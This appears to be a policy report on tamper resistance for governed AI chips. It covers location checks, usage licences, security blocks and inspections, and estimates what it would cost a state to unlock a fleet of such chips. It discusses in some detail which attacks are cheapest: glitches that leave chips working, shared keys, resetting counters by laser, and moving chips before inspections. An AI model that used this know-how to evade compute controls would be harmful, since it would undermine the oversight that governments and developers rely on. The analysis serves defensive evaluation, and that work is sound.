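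A researcher who fails to break into a chip after six months has little to present at a conference. The chip may have been strong, or the researcher may have lacked the right machine or run out of money, and readers cannot easily tell which. The Cambridge group's failure to break the hardware of the IBM 4758 is a rare example of a published failure. Most others appear in print only because a success followed, as with Ledger Donjon's weeks of failed attacks on the DS28C36 using single laser pulses.

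Selective publication can greatly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose 20 capable teams attack similar chips and five succeed, and that 60 per cent of successes but only 5 per cent of failures are published. On average, readers will see three successes and 0.75 failures, which is a success rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 25 per cent. If only 10 per cent of successes are published, the published rate falls to 40 per cent, which is still too high.

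Unpublished failures also make cost estimates too low, because the reported costs of first breaks come from projects that succeeded. If one project in four succeeds and failures cost as much as successes, a sponsor will spend, on average, four times the reported cost for each first break.

Researchers also prefer famous targets. Anderson says the IBM 4758 was a high-profile target partly because of its certificate. An obscure chip may have no published breaks simply because breaking it would bring little recognition.

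Reports about famous products also tend to become more dramatic as people retell them. The digital rights group EFF took The Intercept's report to suggest that researchers had extracted a secret key from Apple's secure element. But the document quoted in the report only describes what extracting the key would allow "if successful". An assessor should read the original claim before counting such a story as a break.

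### What ten years of silence is worth

If a chip has been on sale for ten years and nobody has published a break, how much that should reassure an assessor depends on what share of successful attackers publish.

Suppose attackers have broken 50 of 100 comparable chips, each broken by a single team. If 10 per cent of the breaks are published, 95 chips have a clean record, meaning no published break, but attackers have broken 45 of them, or 47 per cent. A clean record therefore barely lowers the assessor's starting estimate of 50 per cent. If 60 per cent of the breaks are published, 70 chips have a clean record and attackers have broken 20 of them, or 29 per cent.

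In general, if b is the starting estimate that someone has broken the chip and p is the share of breaks that are published, then

chance of a hidden break = b(1 − p) / (1 − bp)

All the inputs in this table are assumptions:

| Starting estimate that someone broke the chip | After ten silent years, if 10% of breaks are published | After ten silent years, if 60% are published |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 9% |
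| 50% | 47% | 29% |
| 80% | 78% | 62% |

The absence of a published break is stronger evidence that a chip is secure if many teams would have broken it if they could. Suppose that five teams would each break the chip if it were breakable, and that each would decide independently whether to publish. The chance that all five would break it and stay silent is 59 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing, and about 1 per cent if each has a 60 per cent chance. If the initial estimate was a 50 per cent chance that the chip is breakable, their silence lowers it to 37 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. However, the decisions may not be independent. Five laboratories bound by similar non-disclosure agreements would probably all keep quiet.

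Nobody can directly measure p, the share of breaks that are published, because the unpublished ones can't be counted. It might be near 60 per cent for a cheap chip on open sale whose maker rewards researchers, and near 10 per cent for a chip available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

The assessor also needs evidence that people tried to break the chip. For example, the clean record of Infineon's encrypted SLE 78 cores is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because anyone who can exploit a flaw in the cryptographic library, as Roche did, has little reason to attack the cores.

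### Getting more results into the open

A bounty rewards people for revealing a success, so it raises the share of breaks that are published. It works best on researchers who already want to publish. A pirate or an intelligence agency may value a working attack at far more than the $20,000 that Raspberry Pi offered for the RP2350. Readers also learn little from a bounty about failed attacks unless the maker reports how many people entered and how long they worked.

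Challenges with open samples can make failed attacks more informative. The maker gives outside researchers the kind of chip that developers lend to certification laboratories, so they can test each defence separately and report which ones held. If researchers must register to receive a chip, the maker can also count how many gave up. But a hostile team could use the same samples to train its side-channel software.

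Publishing part of each certified chip's evaluation report would probably help most, because laboratories already record both failed and successful attacks. A public summary could list the kinds of attack tried, the days spent on each, and the lowest identification and exploitation scores. Every certification scheme would have to require this summary, or makers would choose laboratories in countries that did not.

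Of these remedies, only disclosure duties directly target people who want to stay silent. EchoStar asked the court to make NDS report any EchoStar piracy device it came to possess and allow an inspection. The judge refused because this would have gone beyond the existing order, which he had kept narrow to avoid continual supervision and disputes. A law could impose such a duty on makers and laboratories, but pirates would ignore it and intelligence agencies would seek an exemption. More simply, large buyers can require by contract that the maker report every successful attack it learns of.

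Vendors object that publishing a method helps attackers, and the pay-TV cases partly support them. EchoStar had to replace its cards after a stranger posted instructions for breaking them. The objection is strongest for chips that nobody can update or replace, because a published script removes most of the work of an attack and customers can do little with the warning.

Vendors can also point out that rigorous testing does not require publication. Anderson and Kuhn describe how competing laboratories try to defeat the controls on nuclear weapons, under great secrecy. But the government that relies on those controls sees the results, while someone who buys a commercial chip usually sees only the certificate.

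Secrecy also doesn't stop attackers who work out the method themselves. People were already claiming online in November 2000 that reprogrammed cards could receive EchoStar, a month before the posting that EchoStar blamed for its losses. The vendors' objection is a good reason to withhold scripts, machine settings and the location of a weak point, at least until customers have had time to respond. But buyers need to know which versions an attack affects, what the attacker obtained and how much work it took. Those facts help attackers much less, so the objection does not justify withholding them.

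## What differs between a smartcard and a governed AI chip

Almost all recorded breaks are of small chips that protect a key, a PIN or a program. A governed AI chip is a large, expensive processor that can draw more than a kilowatt, and its attacker may be a state. Some of these differences help the defender and others help the attacker.

### What the proposals ask of the hardware

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides the proposals into mechanisms that let outsiders see how developers use AI chips and mechanisms that enforce rules on that use.

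The simplest proposal is a location report. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with its own key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

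A usage licence goes further, because the chip stops or slows down unless an authority keeps renewing the licence. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

The most ambitious proposals would require proof of what a chip ran, such as a signed statement that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could sign claims about the chip's work and block forbidden computations.

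Reports and proofs depend on a signing key that nobody can copy, whereas a licence depends on a check that nobody can skip.

### Law and products in late 2026

The main American bill, the Chip Security Act, is about chip location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that it would also make exporters report credible evidence of tampering. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of that version becoming law, exported AI chips would need a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them illegally, "to the maximum extent practicable". It permits periodic audits at the buyer's site as one option, so an exporter might comply without changing the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action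 Fund, which campaigns for the bill, stresses that location software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not be a kill switch.

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* reported that the bill and two related ones were likely to be added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiations continued in November, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

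The chip industry's public and private positions differ. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is a member of the association. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes Nvidia's opposition to fear of losing overseas customers' trust.

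Independent assessments of location tracking are cautious. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that location pings backed by physical inspections would produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and that its location would not show which.

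Existing products have some of the functions of a TPM. Nvidia's H100, for example, contains keys fused in at manufacture, checks that its firmware (built-in software) carries a valid signature, and can attest to its state. However, Nvidia designed these features for customers who share hardware in a cloud, and according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s. Ansari considers software location checks possible in the near term, but says hardware-enforced licences and FlexHEG proofs still need research.

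### Which side each difference favours

| Difference from a smartcard | Favours | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| One chip is worth far more | Attacker | The maker can afford stronger protection |
| The attacker may need thousands of chips | Defender | One chip can be enough to steal a model |
| A state may fund the attack | Attacker | The state may have cheaper ways to get computing power |
| Features are much smaller | Defender | The attacker uses a laser or works outside the chip |
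| A server has room and power for an enclosure | Defender | Cooling and repairs weaken the enclosure |
| The maker can update firmware | Defender | The flaw is in the circuit |
| Each chip can have its own key, or none | Defender | The chips share a flaw or a licensing authority |
| The attacker may only have to stop a check | Attacker | The chip has thousands of checks |
| Inspectors may be able to visit | Defender | The chip is in an unknown place |

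### Value, numbers and a state's budget

Someone who breaks a governed AI chip usually wants a working chip, whereas a pay-TV pirate wanted the secret in a card and could throw the card away. The price of AI chips favours the attacker. Data-centre accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so repeating an attack would be worthwhile even if it cost $3,000, the top of the range for the chips already broken.

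The high price of an AI chip also lets the defender spend more on security. An enclosure like the one on IBM's bank module would be impractical on a smartcard, but is affordable on an accelerator. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a rise in security costs from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price would not make their proposal unworkable. Attackers also have to spend more on practice. Tarnovsky ruined chips that cost pennies, while ruining a hundred new accelerators would cost millions of dollars, which a state could easily afford but a small laboratory could not.

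The number of chips an attacker needs to compromise depends on which rule they want to break. According to Aarne and Petrie, getting around limits on training a powerful model would require many compromised chips. A few are enough to run or adapt a model in a forbidden way on a small scale, and one may be enough to steal a model. If the attacker has to open each chip, needing thousands of them favours the defender.

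Ansari goes further and argues that invasive attacks by states "do not scale", because probing or editing thousands of chips is economically implausible. The smartcard record alone does not support this. Tarnovsky reported six or seven hours per chip. At that rate, ten machines running continuously would need about nine months for 10,000 chips, which a determined state could manage. Ansari's conclusion depends on an AI chip being much harder to open or needing many more changes.

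State attackers have far more money than most of the people behind the published breaks. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs mainly against a secret non-state project with $1 billion, and treats a state as a more ambitious case. Even $1 billion is almost 30 times what the leaked American project against commercial security products received in 2012. A large trade in restricted chips already exists. In a study of how Nvidia chips reach China, C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, traced the owners behind a "$4.6B chip importer".

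Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, doubts that any hardware mechanism would withstand such attackers. He considers physical attacks usually "not insurmountable" for a state that can obtain many devices. He also does not take the iPhone's good security record as a guide, because an adversary would invest much more in escaping export controls than anyone invests in unlocking a phone. His view fits the record on most chips, but there is no public example of a state defeating a well-built enclosure.

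Rohlf adds that the mechanism protects nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power. This limits what better tamper resistance can achieve, but also means a state might not bother to attack governed chips if it can easily buy unrestricted ones.

### Small features in a large package

Smartcards typically have 90-nanometre features, whereas AI accelerators use processes below 7 nanometres. Petrie notes that features this small are too fine for the most common focused ion beam (FIB) machines to resolve. This is an advantage against attackers who need to cut a wire or touch it with a needle.

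Small features give less protection against lasers. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 820 square millimetres, so a laser spot 5 micrometres wide, like the one Ledger Donjon used on the TROPIC01, would cover roughly 2,000 of them. A security circuit of 40,000 transistors would occupy a square about 20 micrometres across, so the laser could still target it alone. It is unclear whether the laser could cause a useful fault there, because this record has no published laser faults on processes below 28 nanometres. The chip's mounting may help the attacker. High-performance processors usually sit face down, with the bare back of the silicon towards the cooler, so an attacker who removes the cooler can aim at the transistors without the wiring in the way.

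An AI accelerator also gives attackers more places to attack than a smartcard does. A smartcard keeps its processor and memory on one piece of silicon, but an accelerator exchanges data with separate memory chips, a circuit board and thousands of other accelerators. Kuhn broke the Dallas processor in 1996 by attacking the lines to its external memory. In 2025 researchers showed that attackers with physical access can undermine the security of trusted server processors from outside the chip.

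### An enclosure that has to lose heat

Unlike a smartcard, a server has space for a sealed enclosure and a battery to keep the alarms working, which favours the defender. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard that the IBM 4758 met, and reports no known public break of any of them.

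Those devices have less heat to get rid of than AI chips do. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that even a solid copper wall 2 centimetres thick would make a 700-watt chip about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Designers could instead let air or liquid through, but each opening could let an attacker in. *Technical Options* suggests passing air through metallised foam that leaves no straight path inside, with a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam.

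Repairs also complicate tamper protection, because AI accelerators often fail and a technician opening an enclosure is hard to distinguish from an attacker. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but an attacker who gets through it reaches every chip inside.

False alarms would also be expensive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the enclosure erase its keys after tampering, and optionally disable the AI chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses. Owners of AI chips would have a much stronger reason to demand less sensitive alarms than smartcard makers had when they gave up their clock sensor. The proposal keeps the tamper alarm separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody can trigger it remotely and disable thousands of chips.

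The FlexHEG designers want their hardware to withstand tampering by states, but they have become less confident about existing enclosures. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues called it "unclear" whether states could defeat the best ones. *Technical Options*, from 2025, says they probably can, at an unknown cost per device. It cites no new break, so the change probably reflects caution about what states can do in secret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls resistance to states an active area of research and warns that the current FIPS standard was not written explicitly to cover state attackers. The IBM 4758's record against the Cambridge group is encouraging but falls well short of the FlexHEG goal.

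The estimated development time has not shortened much either. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. More than two years later, *AI Security Priorities* gives the same range for tamper resistance against states. Ansari, who cites the CNAS estimate, adds four years for the chips to become widespread.

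### Updates and keys

Unlike most secure chips, AI accelerators run firmware that the maker can replace after the sale. Petrie and colleagues propose that the enclosed processor block the AI chip unless it receives regular updates, perhaps every three months. This would prevent an owner from using an old, vulnerable version indefinitely.

Rohlf points out that patching is harder when the chip is in an adversary's hands. The adversary can refuse the update and attack whatever mechanism is meant to penalise refusal. Ledger Donjon showed the danger when it forced the TROPIC01 to accept altered firmware. Updates also cannot fix a fault in the circuit, as Raspberry Pi's customers found. Updates help the defender mainly when the maker learns of a software flaw before an adversary has used it to take control.

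Rohlf's most useful test is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. He thinks a designer can at best make the cost grow in proportion, by forcing the attacker to extract a different key from each chip. A programming error common to every chip would instead allow a class break, in which one attack works on all of them. The record supports this distinction. Unique keys limited the damage from the attack on the iPhone's memory but did not help owners of cards with the ROCA flaw.

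Unique keys still need protection. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key behind its location reports. A computer in an approved country could then use the key to answer location checks for a chip somewhere else. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and achieved up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Someone who wants to run the chip would gain little from an extraction method that destroys it, so the main danger is an attack that leaves it working, such as one that uses a side channel.

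Petrie's main design avoids the problem by keeping no secret on the chip. The chip holds only a public key, which can check a licence but cannot create one, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it. The licensing authority still holds the secret key that creates licences, and anyone who stole it could unlock every chip that accepts licences made with it. British intelligence used this kind of theft to get SIM keys. Petrie recommends dividing control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

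### Ten thousand checks instead of one

An attacker who wants to escape a licence only has to make the check malfunction, not learn a secret. This favours the attacker, as the laser attack on the Tangem card showed. *Technical Options* describes a similar weakness in accelerators without glitch protection, where a disturbance during start-up can make the chip accept firmware with an invalid signature.

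Petrie's answer is to build thousands of separate checks, called security blocks, into the chip. Each block works in the same way:

1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number.
3. The block verifies the licence and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block stops doing an essential job, such as routing data.

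The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against glitches and side channels. That is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it doesn't undermine the idea, because blocks four times as large would use only about 2 per cent.

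The number of blocks changes the attack considerably. Hériveaux's double fault on the ATECC608A worked about 94 per cent of the time, but even at that rate an attacker would have virtually no chance of defeating 10,000 blocks at once. The attacker could instead move a laser from block to block while the chip stays powered. At ten seconds per block, a full round would take 28 hours. Petrie's calculations assume two licences a day, so each round would yield about half a day of computing.

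A better attack would target the allowance. If an attacker could set the highest bit of each allowance, as Skorobogatov and Anderson set bits in a microcontroller's memory, one 28-hour round might unlock a chip until somebody switched it off. Petrie suggests that each block keep several copies of its counter, which should make this harder.

The blocks would also share any mistake in their design. The Mifare Classic repeated its random numbers when researchers controlled the timing, and a similar fault here would let an attacker reuse an old licence on every block. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that don't depend on random numbers. The idea is strong in theory, but Petrie reports no chip built this way. Raspberry Pi's experience with its glitch detectors is a reason to wait until outsiders have attacked a real chip before relying on the design.

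### Where inspectors can visit

CNAS recommends making chips tamper-evident first, which it considers relatively feasible, and working towards tamper-proof chips in later generations. It distinguishes between settings where the chip's owner is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. Evidence of tampering could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware.

Ansari makes evidence the standard for states as well. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies what states do with nuclear material through accounting, surveillance and inspections. On this view, governed chips should make cheating more expensive than compliance for commercial and non-state attackers, and ensure a state's tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find.

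The smartcard record supports this for owners who admit inspectors. Invasive attacks leave visible damage, and the test-ban sensors that Anderson and Kuhn described also relied on random visits. Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the owner has tampered with only ten, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Inspections are therefore much better suited to enforcing limits on large training runs than to preventing the theft of a model.

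Sampling could also help against sabotage in the factory, which Ansari considers a more serious threat from states than opening chips one by one. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging some of those in detail. If a batch contains 1,000 compromised devices, this gives a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one. They also propose assigning chips to buyers at random, so that nobody can arrange to receive a compromised batch.

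But an inspector can find only the traces an attack leaves. Glitches and side channels may leave none on the chip itself, so the enclosure has to record that someone got close enough to use them. *Technical Options* notes that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, though doing so unnoticed across much of a data centre would be difficult. An owner who knows the inspection date can also move chips before the inspectors arrive, which is why Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits.

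Evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors can find the chip. This is a serious limit for export controls, the use CNAS considers especially promising in the near term, because smugglers will hide their chips from inspectors. If a chip stops answering location checks, that shows only that something may be wrong. Stopping such a chip from working requires hardware that resists tampering, which is the harder of CNAS's two goals.

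### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about shared weaknesses apply almost unchanged to governed AI chips. One software flaw can defeat a whole generation of chips, a secret design gives no lasting protection, and attackers will bypass a strong component if something beside it is weaker. A security claim about a governed AI chip should therefore cover the firmware, the licensing authority and the connections outside the chip. A high smartcard-style score would not be enough to support that claim, because the scoring method gives little weight to software attacks.

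The prices and times of past attacks are weaker evidence about AI chips, because they come mostly from chips with larger features and nobody has published the cost of defeating thousands of checks on a modern accelerator. The finding that most secure chips stay broken once someone finds a flaw also applies less to AI chips, because their makers can repair some flaws remotely.

Two differences favour the defender of an AI chip. Evidence of tampering, which was useless against pay-TV subscribers, becomes valuable if the chip's owner has to admit inspectors. An attacker who wants computing power also has to keep each chip working, whereas a pirate could destroy a smartcard to extract a secret shared with other cards.

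A break is harder to recover from with governed AI chips than with pay-TV smartcards, where operators could post new cards to their subscribers and sue the pirates. A government that has lost control of smuggled accelerators cannot replace them, and it has no court in which to sue the state that is using them.

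## Estimating the cost of defeating a fleet of governed chips

Ansari claims that opening thousands of AI chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state, but gives no figure. Past attacks on secure chips provide enough data for a rough estimate, although the most useful numbers are from 2010 and are for a much simpler chip.

### The formula

The estimate needs five quantities:

- F is the cost of the first break.
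- c is the cost of one attempt to repeat it on another chip, whether or not the attempt works.
- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- V is the value of the chip lost when an attempt fails.
- N is the number of unlocked chips the attacker wants.

An attacker needs 1/s attempts, on average, for each success. One of those attempts works, which leaves 1/s − 1, or (1 − s)/s, failures, and each failure destroys a chip. Therefore

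cost per success = c/s + V(1 − s)/s

total cost = F + N × [c/s + V(1 − s)/s]

If s is 0.8, for example, the attacker ruins one chip for every four unlocked. The total excludes the price of the chips the attacker unlocks. It also assumes that every attempt takes the same time and is equally likely to succeed, although a real team would get faster and ruin fewer chips with practice.

### Ten thousand chips at 2010 prices

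Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to protect fleets of 10,000 chips or more, so N = 10,000 is a reasonable test. The Infineon break gives F = $200,000 and c = 7 hours × $350 = $2,450. If no attempt fails, the total is about $24.7 million. The work takes 70,000 machine-hours, enough to keep eight machines running day and night for a year. Finishing in a year on ordinary shifts of 2,000 hours would take 35 machines and 35 skilled operators, and finding the operators might be harder than raising the money.

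Some attempts will fail. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, warns people new to rewiring chips with a focused ion beam (FIB) that even experts sometimes fail. Akerson gives no success rate, so s = 0.8 is an assumption. V is $30,000, the price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses for Nvidia's H100. With these values, each success costs $10,562.50 and the total is about $106 million, of which $75 million is for ruined chips.

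This is a floor for attacks that cut into the chip, not a forecast. The chip Tarnovsky attacked had much larger features than an AI accelerator. He also only had to read data from it, whereas someone who unlocks an accelerator needs it to keep working at full power, perhaps for years. Attacks that leave the chip closed could cost far less than this floor.

### The same sum at 2026 prices

Hourly FIB prices have changed little. NC State's *Pricing* (2026) lists $263 an hour for outside companies to use its FIB, plus $184 an hour for a staff operator. Clemson's *Billing Rates* lists $175 an hour for a similar machine without an operator. Seven hours at NC State's rates, including the operator, would cost $3,129.

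Chips have become much more expensive. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) reported in April that a server with eight B300 accelerators cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China, where the US restricts sales. The US price is $68,750 per accelerator if the rest of the server is assigned no value. By late November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million, or $425,000 per accelerator, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Asking prices may be well above what buyers pay. Caijing's *倒卖B300*, an article about reselling these servers, follows a middleman who spent nearly two months on the Shenzhen trade without completing a deal and met several supposed buyers he took for frauds.

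The table keeps F at $200,000 and N at 10,000.

| Chance of success (s) | Chips destroyed | Total if V = $68,750 | Total if V = $425,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $31 million | $31 million |
| 80% | 2,500 | $211 million | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | 10,000 | $750 million | $4.3 billion |
| 20% | 40,000 | $2.9 billion | $17 billion |

The last column probably overstates the loss. It uses the price of working chips, and a locked chip should sell for less because the buyer still has to unlock it.

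At an 80 per cent success rate and the American price, unlocking adds about $21,000 to the cost of each chip. In April, Chinese buyers were already paying about $56,000 more per chip than American buyers, so a smuggler could have covered this expense. On these inputs, Ansari's claim is wrong. The secret $1 billion project that Petrie designs against could buy 10,000 chips for $688 million and unlock them for $211 million, but it could not afford to do both at a 50 per cent success rate.

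Finding that many chips may also be feasible. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers proposed deals for thousands of B300s after the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in November. The chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to those companies.

### What changes the answer most

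If every chip shares the same secret, the attacker's total cost does not depend on N. The attacker pays for the first break and at most one more success, a total of about $221,000, or $22 for each of the 10,000 chips. A backdoor added at the factory has the same effect. If the maker used a different secret for each of ten batches, the total would rise only to about $411,000.

V drops out of the formula when a failed attack leaves the chip unharmed. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) cites an earlier survey's conclusion that many fault-injection attacks can be repeated with about $1,000 of equipment. These include voltage glitches against protected environments on AMD and Intel processors. Attacks with light or electromagnetic pulses often take more money and skill. If each attempt on a governed chip took one hour of labour at $50, worked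 80 per cent of the time and did no damage when it failed, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $825,000, including the first break. That is less than two B300 servers cost in America. A maker that tested only invasive attacks could overstate the cost by a factor of about 250.

Independent checks on each chip work in the defender's favour, because they raise c and lower s together. According to Petrie, an attacker would have to disable most of a chip's security blocks without damaging the logic beside them. If that took 5,000 edits of ten minutes each, one chip would occupy a machine for 833 hours and c would be $372,500, over five times the price of the chip. A single bad edit could also ruin all the work:

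| Chance that one edit does no damage | Chance that the chip survives 5,000 edits | Total for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 61% | $6.6 billion |
| 99.9% | 0.7% | $656 billion |

The second total is for an attacker who discovers the damage only at the end. Testing along the way would save a lot of machine time, but the attack would still be extremely expensive, so Ansari is right in this case.

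But these totals apply only if the attacker has to edit every block by hand. A 28-hour round of resetting each block's allowance in turn with a laser would cost only about $12,400 at the same hourly rate, though nobody has demonstrated such an attack. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of security unless the maker also knows how long it takes to defeat one.

Inspection adds an expected penalty to the total, equal to the chance of discovery times what the owner would lose. If the owner would forfeit all 10,000 chips, a 50 per cent chance of discovery adds $344 million to the $211 million. The chance of discovery depends on how well inspectors recognise altered chips. If an owner has altered one chip in ten and inspectors recognise every altered chip, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of exposing the owner. If they recognise only one altered chip in five, the chance falls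 to 45 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that recognition gets harder as features shrink. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes a public set of microscope images for checking chips against their designs. The chips have features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In an early analysis, the researchers missed alterations only on the 28-nanometre chips, and AI accelerators have even smaller features. Those tests concerned changes made during manufacture, and a hole cut afterwards should be easier to see.

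A more expensive first break makes little difference to a state that wants to defeat a whole fleet. Raising F a hundredfold, to $20 million, increases the total from $211 million to $231 million. For someone who needs only one chip, perhaps to steal a model, even an F of $200,000 is about nine-tenths of the total cost. A high F therefore protects mainly against attackers who have small budgets or need only a few chips.

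### How wrong the inputs could be

Only V has a public market price. The other inputs come from older chips or are assumptions, and the last column below is a rough judgement.

| Input | Public evidence on advanced AI chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| F | No published break of a governed AI chip | 100 times too low, or more |
| c | Rental prices for general-purpose machines, no hours per chip | Tenfold either way, far more with many checks |
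| s | None | Anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1 |
| V | American prices and Chinese asking prices | About sixfold, depending on the market |
| N | Depends on the attacker's aim | From one chip to tens of thousands |

F is almost certainly too low for an invasive attack, since ruining 100 B300s while practising would cost $6.9 million by itself. The attacker would also need a better machine than the ones universities rent out. Petrie is right that common FIBs are too coarse for chips below 7 nanometres, but Thermo Fisher Scientific sells a system made for editing those chips. Chipmakers need such tools to repair their own prototypes, so a state with an advanced chip industry would probably have the machines and people trained to use them.

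Some newer designs may close one route for a while by placing power lines across the back of the chip, where engineers and attackers usually get in. But chipmakers still have to find faults in these chips, and Intel's engineers are already working on ways to do so, judging by the title of a conference talk by Senger, Posada and colleagues (2025), *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery*. Attackers could use the same methods, so an estimate of c made when a chip goes on sale could be too high a few years later.

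The largest source of uncertainty in the estimate is s. Lowering s from 80 to 20 per cent multiplies the total by almost 14 at the American chip price. No public experiment on an advanced accelerator shows which figure is closer, so any single cost given for defeating a fleet depends mostly on a guess about s.

### Evidence to demand before accepting a claim

A developer that plans to rely on governed chips, or a regulator asked to approve them, should ask the maker to replace these guesses with measurements. A certificate or a list of countermeasures is not enough. The maker should supply:

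1. A definition of failure. The claim should state which rule the chip enforces, against whom, and how many unlocked chips would defeat its purpose. Resistance to the theft of 10,000 chips' worth of computing says little about the theft of one model.
2. Results from outside teams that attacked the finished chip, made in the process used for the version on sale. The teams need open samples and many months. They should report the hours, machines and ruined chips for the first success and for repeats separately, and they should report failures too.
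3. Separate results for software attacks, glitches and side channels, because these can leave the chip working and so cost the least per chip.
4. A list of everything the chips have in common, including keys, firmware, circuit designs and the licensing authority, with the consequences if each one fails.
5. Evidence that the checks on a chip are independent. A team that has defeated one block should attack the second and the hundredth, and report how much time it saved.
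6. A blind trial of inspections, in which inspectors receive altered and untouched chips without knowing which are which. Both missed alterations and false alarms matter.
7. A design that outsiders can examine, and images of sampled chips showing that the product matches it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* already makes full openness a condition for rival states to trust the same device.
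8. A plan for the day the chip is broken, covering who must be told, what an update could repair and who would pay for replacements.

The last item could be the most expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects checks built into AI chips to have flaws that makers can't repair without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper suggests putting the checks on separate hardware, which a maker could improve without redesigning the AI chip.

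The attack tests are cheap by comparison, since 20 B300s cost about $1.4 million. If a capable team tried one invasive method on all 20 and failed every time, that would be evidence, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that s is below 14 per cent for that team and method. With s below 14 per cent, unlocking 10,000 chips that way would cost at least $4.5 billion at the American chip price and the c used above. A better team might succeed much more often, so the maker would have to repeat the test as methods improve.
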